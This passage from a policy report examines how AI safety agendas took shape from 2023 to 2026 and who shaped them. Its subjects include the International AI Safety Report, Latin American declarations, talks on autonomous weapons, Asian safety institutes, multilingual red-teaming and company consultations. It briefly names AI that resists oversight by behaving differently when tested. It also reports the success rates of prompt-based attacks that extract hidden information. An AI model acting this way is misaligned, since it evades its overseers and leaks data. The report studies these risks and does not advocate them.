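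The location of a person's employer doesn't establish where they come from or what they think. Chinasa Okolo, who has criticised safety debates for neglecting present harms, worked in Washington and belonged to the 2025 writing group, though not to the 2026 one. The 2026 edition also had more outside reviewers from the Global South than the 2025 edition. They included the African Centre for Technology Studies, India's Digital Futures Lab, and the companies Digital Umuganda from Rwanda and Qhala from Kenya. Reviewers can point out mistakes and omissions, but someone else has usually decided what a draft is about before they see it.

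Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could ask to have their disagreement noted in the report. The appendix to the interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), contains only one such note, from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He thought the tone was too negative, wanted later versions to cover effects on education, information and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Many critics in the South were asking for similar coverage, but no panel member from the South did so in the appendix.

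The contents pages of the two later editions list no appendix for differing views. Its absence could mean that the members agreed, or that Bengio's team accepted their comments before the final draft. Some officials may also have seen little to gain from publicly objecting to a scientific report.

### The harms that lost their sections

In 2024 Bengio wrote that he wanted the next version to say more about the global "AI divide" and the environment. Both had their own sections in January 2025. By February 2026 they were gone, along with four others:

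| Edition | Harms with their own section |
|---|---|
| Both | Fake or criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs |
| January 2025 only | Bias, the divide in AI research and development, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright |
| February 2026 only | Human autonomy |

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, and a footnote gives examples of what it leaves out. The examples don't include the research divide or market concentration, which may matter most to governments that depend on foreign companies for AI. The research divide resembles the unequal access that the African Union counts as a risk.

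The change was visible before the new edition came out. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) concentrated on new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems.

Bengio and colleagues had a reasonable argument for narrowing the report's scope, since they thought careful analysis would be most valuable where uncertainty was greatest. But they were also relying on the UN's scientific panel to cover the harms they left out. Governments were still negotiating over that panel when planning for the 2026 edition ended in July 2025, and the General Assembly created it a month later.

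India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the same edition. He said that for India and the Global South, safety was tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. The published text therefore included a Southern government's priorities, but in the foreword. Vaishnaw also described the report as covering concentration of power, although that topic no longer had its own section.

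The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that Britain will provide the report's secretariat until participating countries agree on a long-term international home. The scientists are independent of the British government, and a permanent host in another country might have chosen the same scope.

### Could the guests change the agenda?

Critics argue that a few powerful countries and companies decided what AI safety meant before others joined. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* traces this to the concentration of companies and research institutions in a few countries, which gives those countries a dominant voice in setting principles and standards. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, warn that a "narrow group of dominant actors" could shape safety rules in exclusive forums.

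The dates at Bletchley partly support them. The British government announced five objectives on 4 September 2023. The first four concerned frontier AI and safety research, the fifth was about showing AI's good uses, and none mentioned bias or inequality. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) set out the summit's scope on 25 September, and the guest list came out by 31 October, the day before the summit. These publication dates don't show when the invitations went out or what governments said in private. But delegates agreed the declaration on the first day, so diplomats had probably settled most of it in advance.

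At least some of the guests seem to have broadened the declaration, which went beyond the objectives to cover bias, the digital divide and help for developing countries. But the new institutions mostly followed the original plan.

Counting signatures doesn't resolve the dispute. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an index of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five main international texts on AI safety, and treats this as a severe lack of participation. But the count doesn't distinguish countries that refused to sign from those that nobody had asked.

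The main reply to the critics is that testing a frontier model before release takes the developer's permission, skilled engineers and a lot of computing power, and few states have all three. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists technical capability, research infrastructure and geographical diversity among the factors that could decide who takes part in summits. Even the hosts had limited access to models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to early testing had not yet given the British institute access.

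This is a good argument against expecting every country to run such tests, but it doesn't explain the membership well. China builds frontier models but was absent from the testing plan, so "aligned interests" must have counted as well as capability. Kenya joined the network without having an institute. The first two joint tests also used models that outsiders could download, so testers needed skills and hardware but not special permission.

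Developing countries could help choose the tests long before they could run them, because people don't need access to a model to say which harms it should be tested for. For example, a Nigerian election official can describe the kind of false audio that would cause riots, and an engineer in London or Singapore can check whether a model will produce it.

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) makes a related case for including these countries from the start. If they have to fight for a voice, it argues, they will probably become suspicious and give weak support to what others propose. It also argues that they matter even if they can't build highly capable AI, because many citizens of rich countries, including immigrants from the South, would object to excluding people who have to live with the effects.

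Those effects include frontier risks as well as present harms. Wiaterek and colleagues estimate that a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government cost about 2.4% of the country's yearly output, and they worry that more capable AI will make such attacks more frequent and severe. Costa Rica did not attend the Bletchley summit, but it had as much reason as most of the countries that did to care whether anyone tested AI models for hacking ability.

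## Latin America: researchers' declarations, divided governments and autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2026

Costa Rica wasn't at the Bletchley summit, but in February 2023 it had hosted a conference on another severe risk from AI: autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Nearly every Latin American and Caribbean government there backed a treaty on these weapons. Two weeks later, AI researchers meeting in Uruguay published a statement on AI's harms that didn't mention weapons. The region's priorities therefore seem to differ among its researchers, science ministers and diplomats.

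### What the researchers wrote in Montevideo

The researchers presented the Montevideo Declaration on 10 March 2023, the last day of KHIPU, a Latin American machine-learning event inspired by Africa's Deep Learning Indaba. KHIPU's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025) says that more than 200 participants wrote and signed it. Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital rights group, counted more than 100 experts a few days after the meeting, so some people probably signed later. The signatories included the prominent US-based computer scientists Peter Norvig, Stuart Russell and Moshe Vardi.

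The declaration calls on developers to consider a system's social value and risks before they build it. It recommends ways to prevent harm, detect it early and suspend technologies whose risks are unacceptable. It also states that productivity gains should lead directly to better working conditions.

The organisers may have influenced the declaration's emphasis on culture. Before the meeting, they asked participants, "Why is Latin American cultural diversity important for AI?", and KHIPU says the answers helped motivate the declaration. Most respondents said that Latin Americans supply data for AI but have too small a part in developing it. The question presupposed that diversity was important and didn't mention risks, so the answers can't show whether respondents worried more about culture than about, say, cyberattacks.

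The researchers presented their declaration on 10 March, and the open letter backed by Elon Musk, which called for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, is dated 22 March. The declaration can't have been a reply to the letter, although El Dipló's *Automatización y dependencia* (2023) presents it as partly that. Russell signed both texts. The declaration is therefore poor evidence that Latin American researchers rejected the letter's concerns.

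### What the ministers kept, softened and added

That October, ministers and senior officials met in Santiago, Chile, and adopted the *Declaración de Santiago* (Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades, 2023). Twenty countries signed, including Argentina and Brazil, according to InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The two declarations raise these harms, in this order:

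| | Researchers, March 2023 | Ministers, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stereotypes and deeper inequality | Fear and uncertainty about work |
| 2 | Harm to people and the environment | Threats to privacy and personal data |
| 3 | Unemployment and insecure work | Effects on democracy and the state |
| 4 | Loss of Latin American cultural heritage | New inequalities |
| 5 | Latin Americans used only as suppliers of data and cheap labelling | The same |
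| 6 | Weak national control over AI strategy and rules | Stereotypes and deeper inequality |
| 7 | Exaggerated claims about what AI can do | Discrimination, exclusion and gender bias |
| 8 | Danger to many people's dignity and rights for the convenience of a few | Wider divisions within and between countries |
| 9 | | Developing countries' absence from global decisions |

Neither text says that the order is a ranking, and the ministers return to work later and call monitoring it a priority.

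The ministers copied some of the researchers' wording and credited it in two of their eight footnotes, which cite the Montevideo Declaration for the passages on data suppliers and stereotypes. This is unusually clear evidence for the second test of inclusion, a changed text, because the footnotes show where the words came from. But the ministers added a phrase to the passage on data suppliers about taking "national and regional priorities and capacities" into account, which gives governments more room to decide how much they can do.

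The ministers softened the researchers' most demanding proposals. The researchers wanted "proactive and effective measures" against unemployment and insecure work, while the ministers promised to monitor AI's effects on workers and consider protecting them if that proved justified. The ministers also replaced the call to suspend dangerous technologies with an analysis of whether new laws were needed, and dropped the warning about exaggerated claims. They covered environmental damage only as part of "sustainability", in long lists of principles.

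The ministers also added privacy, democracy and gender, drawing partly on UN and UNESCO texts cited in the footnotes. They asked for more investment and shared computing power, and set up a Chilean-led working group to prepare a regional AI council. Officials have to attract companies as well as restrain them, so these additions are unsurprising.

Ministers met again in Montevideo in October 2024 and adopted a *Declaración de Montevideo* (Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades, 2024), which is easily confused with the researchers' text. They approved a roadmap for 2026 and 2027 at a third summit, in Santo Domingo in June 2026. An OECD database entry, still headed *Declaración de Montevideo*, lists the roadmap's themes, including regulation, the future of work, vulnerable groups and the environment. Work and the environment were on the researchers' 2023 list, but UNESCO, which supported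 the summit, had also promoted them.

Neither 2023 declaration mentions weapons, extinction or loss of control over advanced AI. But about a week after the Santiago meeting, Brazil and Chile signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm. A government may leave a risk out of one text because it is addressing that risk elsewhere, so these omissions are weak evidence of indifference.

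### Almost no surveys

No published survey appears to have asked a broad sample of Latin American AI researchers to rank AI's risks. International studies of expert opinion and news coverage contain almost no information about the region. The Latin American AI Index, which Chile's national AI centre produces with a UN commission, scores countries on infrastructure, research and governance, but doesn't measure what researchers fear.

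A few small groups in the region study catastrophic risks. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works in Spanish, covers AI, pandemics and sudden failures of the food supply. Some Latin American researchers therefore share these concerns, but we can't tell from these groups how common the concerns are, because their members chose to work on the subject.

KHIPU could fill much of this gap by asking its participants one open question about what worries them most. The answers would still over-represent researchers who are comfortable in English and live in large cities. KHIPU's diversity committee recommended adding Spanish and Portuguese, and the organisers noticed that a large majority of applicants came from big cities.

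### Brazil's bill and Argentina's refusal to regulate in advance

Brazil and Argentina both signed the declaration in Santiago, but their governments now want nearly opposite policies. Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, would set stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. Organisations would have to assess high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and people could challenge some automated decisions. The bill would ban a few uses, including social scoring by the state.

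The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, after taking social media algorithms off the high-risk list. Its version bans autonomous weapons but exempts AI developed and used only for national defence, so the ban would hardly restrict the armed forces.

The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has repeatedly postponed its vote on the bill. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted an agreement with the Senate first, and the deputy in charge of the bill was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the elections. By October, 37 other proposals were attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China,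 regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber had still not voted on 19 November, though the government wanted the bill passed by the end of the year, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026).

Brazil's electoral court moved faster, banning deepfakes in campaigns in 2024. Startupi describes the court's requirements for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe. The court already had the power to make election rules and a fixed deadline for them, so its speed doesn't prove that Brazilians consider false election videos worse than biased hiring software.

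Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants special laws to attract AI companies. In a June 2026 Financial Times column, he proposed a legal regime to promote the industry while keeping AI "unregulated", according to La Capital de Mar del Plata's *Milei promueve el desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial en Argentina*. He also wants the law to allow companies run by AI, an idea La Nación asked several experts about in *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026). In September he promised tax benefits and rejected preventive controls, saying that prudence didn't mean fear, according to *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026) on the political site Política Argentina.

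There is a reasonable argument for Milei's approach. Legislators who write rules early may misjudge which harms will occur, and a middle-income country that regulates first may lose investment without making anyone safer. Courts can still punish fraud or award damages after something goes wrong.

But lawsuits work only if victims can find out who harmed them and the defendant can pay. An AI-run company may have few assets and no obvious person to hold responsible. And no court can compensate people properly for an irreversible disaster. El Día's *Milei y una Argentina sin regulaciones para la IA* (2026) summarises concerns from a New York Times article, including legal responsibility, pressure on resources and political disinformation.

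Argentina signed the Santiago Declaration less than two months before Milei took office, but this did little to restrain him, because the declaration is not a treaty and its main promise on regulation was to begin an analysis. Not all Argentine researchers shared his view. Luciana Benotti and Laura Alonso Alemany of the National University of Córdoba had signed the Montevideo Declaration, which called for suspending technologies that pose unacceptable risks.

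### The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Latin American governments have agreed much more about autonomous weapons than about regulating companies. The UN debate began in 2013, when Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, asked governments to halt the development of lethal autonomous robots. Pakistan called for a ban that May. Cuba, Ecuador and Egypt did the same in 2014 at the first Geneva talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

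By August 2020, Human Rights Watch had counted 30 countries that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Fifteen were Latin American, eight were African, and Austria was the only European Union member. The group of African states in Geneva had also called in 2018 for a ban on weapons outside human control.

At a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They wanted the treaty to prohibit some weapons, regulate others and keep people in meaningful control of the use of force. Caribbean governments issued their own declaration that September, and West African governments followed in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

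The Global South wasn't unanimous on autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on them by 152 votes to four, with India, Mali, Russia and Belarus voting against. India argued that the issue belonged in the Geneva talks. It also has a large army and an arms industry, so it had more to lose from a ban than Costa Rica, which has had no army since the 1940s.

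The Geneva talks reached a deadline in November 2026 because UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start that year. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing those negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia also forced the cancellation of some formal meetings by objecting to the rules of procedure.

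On 21 November, after talks that ran past 4 a.m., the delegates agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether these would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but accepted that people could view it less favourably. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

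The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so Panama formally has the same power as Russia to block a decision. A government can use that power to prevent a treaty but not to get one adopted. On the tests of inclusion, the treaty's supporters had seats and helped put new rules on the agenda, but they couldn't make those rules binding, as they had asked.

Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to consider negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did this in 1997 and 2008, and both efforts produced treaties. But the US, Russia and Israel stayed out of both and could stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might still make the weapons less acceptable, but major powers would probably give up autonomous drones less readily than landmines, because they expect drones to matter more in future wars.

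### Whether the South cares only about everyday harms

This history suggests that governments in the South care about more than everyday harms such as bias and job loss. Fully autonomous weapons were mostly a future possibility when Heyns and Pakistan warned about them in 2013. Even in 2026, ABC News reports, activists knew of only a few cases of drones attacking targets independently. Dozens of developing countries were asking for rules before the danger became common, and people worried about loss of control argue for limits on frontier AI in the same way.

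Latin American governments' support for a ban on autonomous weapons is limited evidence of how they rank these weapons against other harms. Most of them don't build such weapons, so they would give up little under a ban, and diplomats can support one without taking money from labour inspectors or data protection offices. The region also has a long tradition of arms control, including a 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons there, so its diplomats may have been responding more to the fact that these are weapons than to their autonomy.

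Supporting a ban on autonomous weapons also doesn't require any belief about superintelligence. An autonomous drone can kill the wrong people while working exactly as designed, and the remedy is to stop commanders from delegating the decision to kill. That remedy would do little to prevent loss of control over frontier AI. A Mexican diplomat could consistently want a treaty on autonomous weapons and think loss of control is science fiction. Nobody has surveyed the region's diplomats or researchers to find out how many hold both views.

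## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Southeast Asia, 2023 to 2026

Japan, South Korea and Singapore have AI safety institutes and seats in the international testing network, which no Latin American country has. Japan negotiated a voluntary code for AI developers with other rich democracies, while South Korea passed a binding law and Singapore brought American and Chinese scientists together to agree on research. Most of the evidence about risk priorities covers governments and the experts they invited, because no published survey appears to compare what AI researchers in these countries fear.

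### Japan's voluntary code

Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process at that May's summit. By the end of the year the members had agreed on 11 voluntary actions for organisations that build the most advanced AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks developers to test models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. It lists these risks for testers to consider:

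- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- disinformation and other threats to democracy and human rights
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or industry

The code doesn't present this order as a ranking. Job loss isn't on the list, and Japan's own 2019 AI principles didn't include it either.

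In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a system for developers to report how they follow the code. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 24 reports by late November: nine from Japan, seven from the US, one from South Korea, and none from Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America. The reports are hard to compare because they ran from 9 to 60 pages and most covered company-wide practices. The OECD does not certify that developers who report are following the code. A simpler version of the system came out in May 2026, and the OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that promised to use it, including OpenAI and a Korean preparatory school.

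Japan also recruited other governments to a Friends Group, which had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026. Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Cambodia and Vietnam joined during 2024, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They joined after the G7 had written the code, so their membership isn't evidence that they influenced it. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) plans mostly workshops, courses and websites, all voluntary. Joining doesn't make a country's companies eligible to report, because eligibility depends on the country's links to the OECD or a related partnership.

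### What Japan's safety institute evaluates

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute, J-AISI, in February 2024. J-AISI (2026) describes its work as supporting the government, examining evaluation methods and acting as a national hub. It mainly helps companies test their own systems.

J-AISI defines AI safety broadly. Its *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* ("Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety") includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and lists psychological and economic harm among the risks to reduce. The first version, from September 2024, listed ten things for developers to check: harmful output, false information and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended uses, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality, and whether others can verify the system. Information useful to terrorists came under harmful output, but loss of control had no heading of its own. J-AISI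 expanded the guide in July 2026 to cover AI agents.

J-AISI is also developing tests for particular industries, which it says should help companies adopt AI in ways that address problems in healthcare, labour and ageing. This is consistent with the government's long-held view of AI as a remedy for a shrinking workforce.

Hacking became a more urgent concern in Japan in May 2026, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered cybersecurity measures as soon as possible because of concern about Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026). The government had also drafted a plan to double the staff of Japan's AI safety institute, and the plan mentioned criminal misuse and disinformation, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*.

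### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI and generative AI. High-impact AI could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as healthcare, energy, drinking water, hiring, lending and criminal investigation. Companies that provide it must manage its risks, explain its results as far as they can and keep it under human oversight. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and label deepfakes.

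The other kind is frontier AI. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life if training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations and it meets some further conditions. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, just below the threshold. This test is easy to apply, but it measures only the size of the training run, and a smaller model could still be dangerous if it were good at hacking.

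South Korea's AI Basic Act covers both everyday and frontier risks, but its penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law bans no uses outright and exempts AI that serves only defence or national security. Civil society groups complained that it did too little for people harmed by AI, while start-ups complained that its definitions were vague.

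South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute. It has separate teams for policy and international cooperation, for evaluation, and for research. Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, presented it as a partner for companies. The science ministry is responsible for enforcing the law.

The institute does some of its testing jointly with Singapore. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* page describes a test of whether AI agents could complete 12 realistic tasks, including customer service, without leaking data. Agents sometimes finished the task but mishandled data, so checking only the result would have missed the problem.

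### ASEAN's guide and its voluntary rules

Digital ministers from the ASEAN countries endorsed a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024. It lists six risks of generative AI:

- mistakes, and people treating a chatbot as if it were human
- inaccurate answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of intellectual property
- leaks of private or confidential information
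- bias learned from training data

The ASEAN guide does not list weapons or self-copying models, though the Hiroshima list includes both. This is weak evidence that Southeast Asian officials dismissed these risks, because the guide is for organisations that use AI commercially, not for armies or frontier laboratories. ASEAN published an expanded guide on generative AI in 2025, and under the Friends Group's plan for 2026, Japan and Singapore are to compare it with the Hiroshima code.

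ASEAN had several reasons to keep the guide voluntary. Its members decide by consensus and avoid interfering in one another's affairs, and the bloc has no regulator to enforce an AI law. Singapore has far more capacity than Laos or Myanmar, so any single set of duties would be too weak for some members or impossible for others. Governments also wanted investment. Reuters reported in October 2023 that officials had sent a draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, while European officials were urging Asian governments to adopt stricter rules.

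ASEAN's regional AI guide is voluntary, and members can still pass their own laws, as Vietnam did when it adopted a binding AI law in December 2025. ASEAN's choice of a voluntary guide therefore shows what its members could agree on together, rather than each country's domestic preferences.

### How scientists wrote the Singapore Consensus

Singapore has a small population and no company at the frontier of AI, but good relations with both the US and China. On 26 April 2025 it hosted a conference on AI safety research for more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, and Chinese universities and laboratories.

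The result was a list of research problems by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A committee of eight wrote a draft from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas. All the participants could comment, and the organisers revised the text over several rounds to keep what most of them agreed on. A second conference, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had participants from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the document with a committee of 14. By employer, the committee members came from only four countries:

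| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US | 3 | 4 |
| China | 2 | 5 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 1 | 3 |

The Japanese and Korean institutes sent contributors in both years but had nobody on either committee. No 2025 contributor was from an institution in India, Africa or any Southeast Asian country besides Singapore. The 2026 list added contributors from India's IT ministry, the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei.

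The 2025 document sorts problems into three areas: measuring risks, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It doesn't rank the areas. The 2026 version adds a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse, and puts three problems first:

- growing misuse, especially cyberattacks and AI-made sexual abuse images, along with the danger of biological weapons
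- the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months
- AI that resists oversight, for example by behaving differently when it detects a test

Restricting open-weight models poses a particularly difficult trade-off for Southeast Asia, because it could reduce misuse but also make the region more dependent on foreign companies' closed models. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for the region's languages that includes versions built on Google's open-weight Gemma.

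Song and colleagues acknowledge that researchers define key terms in incompatible ways, so their glossary explains only their own usage. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues make the same point about "alignment", which some researchers use for an AI's goals and others for its behaviour. They also acknowledge that assessing loss of control still relies more on prediction than on observation.

Both documents exclude policy research, so participants didn't have to agree on whether to slow AI development, what to require of companies or who should pay. This made consensus easier to reach but less informative. A Chinese official and an American engineer can both want better tests for hacking ability and still disagree about who should see the results. According to the 2026 document, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and better methods won't be enough unless companies have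 stronger incentives to use them.

### Testing models in Asian languages

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital industry, organised a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make models produce harmful output. It brought 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to Singapore to look for cultural bias in four models: Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION. Another 308 people took part online that December.

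The testers' concerns varied by country. Before the exercise, South Koreans put gender, region and physical appearance first. Thais chose national identity, wealth and region, while Vietnamese chose region, gender and age. Indians added caste as a priority. A standard bias test designed for the US would include only some of these categories.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these results for the in-person exercise:

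| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers testers flagged as biased | 829 | 1,380 |
| Flags that annotators upheld | 408 | 927 |
| Share upheld | 49.2% | 67.2% |

These percentages are the share of flagged answers that annotators upheld as biased, not the share of all answers that were biased. If a tester tries 100 prompts, flags ten answers and has six upheld, the percentage is 60%, although annotators found bias in only six of the 100 answers. The gap between the columns is too large to be chance, but the models may not be the only cause. People connected with IMDA judged the English answers, while an annotator from each country judged those in that country's language and may have been stricter or better at recognising local insults. The testers' prompts also differed. IMDA accepts that the results are only indicative.

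The exercise is still good evidence that an English-only test can miss bias. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Thai or Malay, and a tester may not recognise bias even when it appears in English. When asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Translating the test wouldn't have helped someone in California notice these stereotypes.

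In a second exercise, in January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, tried to extract hidden information from simulated AI applications. They attempted the same seven challenges in English and a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four kinds. Two worked clearly better in regional languages (59% against 48% in English, and 53% against 22%), and a third worked about equally well. The fourth, which relied on social and cultural cues, worked less well in regional languages (26% against 38%). Practice on one version of a challenge could also have helped testers with the other. English results were therefore a poor guide to results in other languages, but the other languages were not always less safe.

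### Agenda or venue

The Hiroshima code is weak evidence that Japan changed AI risk priorities. Its first five risks closely follow a list in the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from American AI companies in July 2023, with a nearly identical remark that hacking ability can also help defenders. The G7 added threats to democracy and events that set off harmful chain reactions, but Japan mainly brought an American list to a wider audience. The reporting system was newer, though the G7 worked it out under Italy's presidency and the OECD runs it.

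Singapore's clearest achievement was also as a host. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped plan the 2025 conference, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise. He wasn't a neutral judge, but getting scientists from rival countries to sign one list is harder than providing a venue. The list drew heavily on work by Western institutions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute. The 2026 version translates its priorities into seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health. Cultural bias isn't one of them, even though IMDA helped organise both projects.

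Japan wants to host AI talks again. In December 2025, Takaichi told officials to arrange an AI summit in Japan as early as possible (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*, 2025). The Seoul summit suggests that a host can add a theme, such as inclusion, without drawing more attention to bias.

Language testing is the strongest evidence that the work programme changed. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the testing network's joint exercise across languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, and network representatives observed the 2026 red-teaming. Ministers in Seoul had already asked for such tests, so the idea wasn't Singapore's alone. The network began testing in Asian languages but did not take up cultural bias, the harm that Singapore's first testers had looked for.

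## Whom the leading AI companies consulted, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the big AI companies have run their own consultations, several of which reached people in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The companies mostly asked users or the general public how a chatbot should behave, and much less often asked specialists in those regions which harms to test for. Singapore's first testers looked for cultural bias in models from Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, but it was a government agency that recruited them.

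The two groups know different things. A shopkeeper in Lagos can say whether she wants a chatbot to discuss politics with her, but she probably doesn't know which false messages spread fastest in the week before a Nigerian election. A local disinformation researcher might know, and could write a test for those messages, but has no special authority over how the shopkeeper's chatbot should talk to her.

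The largest consultation by far was Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which the company's chatbot, Claude, interviewed its own users in 70 languages. These were the main exercises:

| Date | Company | People | Places | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | OpenAI | General public | US | Which AI risks matter most |
| 2023 | Anthropic | About 1,000, general public | US | Rules for a chatbot |
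| October 2023 | Meta | 1,545, general public | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | Principles for chatbots |
| October 2024 | Meta | 887, general public | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | Personalised and human-like AI agents |
| 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000, general public | 19 countries | Which answers a chatbot should give |
| November 2025 | Meta and five others | 503, general public | India, US | AI agents |
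| November 2025 | Meta | 550, general public | India, US | Privacy and wearable devices |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users | 159 countries | Hopes and worries about AI |

### Rules for chatbots

Anthropic started with existing opinion polls. In June 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at the company gave one of its models 2,556 questions from two international surveys and compared its answers with those of people in each country. The model's answers were most like those of people in the US and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from China or Russia would, the model came closer to opinion there, but it sometimes seemed to rely on stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably help. Anthropic doesn't appear to have linked any rule to this study. Its rules for Claude already favoured answers less likely to offend a non-Western audience,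 but its own staff had chosen that principle.

Later that year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco group that develops ways for the public to influence technology, asked members of the public to help choose rules for Anthropic's chatbot. CIP wanted public input because it expected generative AI to affect how people work and communicate on a mass scale. The invitation in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reads "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The participants, all American, could vote on proposed rules or add their own.

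In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the results and found it less biased than one trained on Anthropic's rules. At least one suggestion also reached a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights and credited this exercise, though the public consulted was American.

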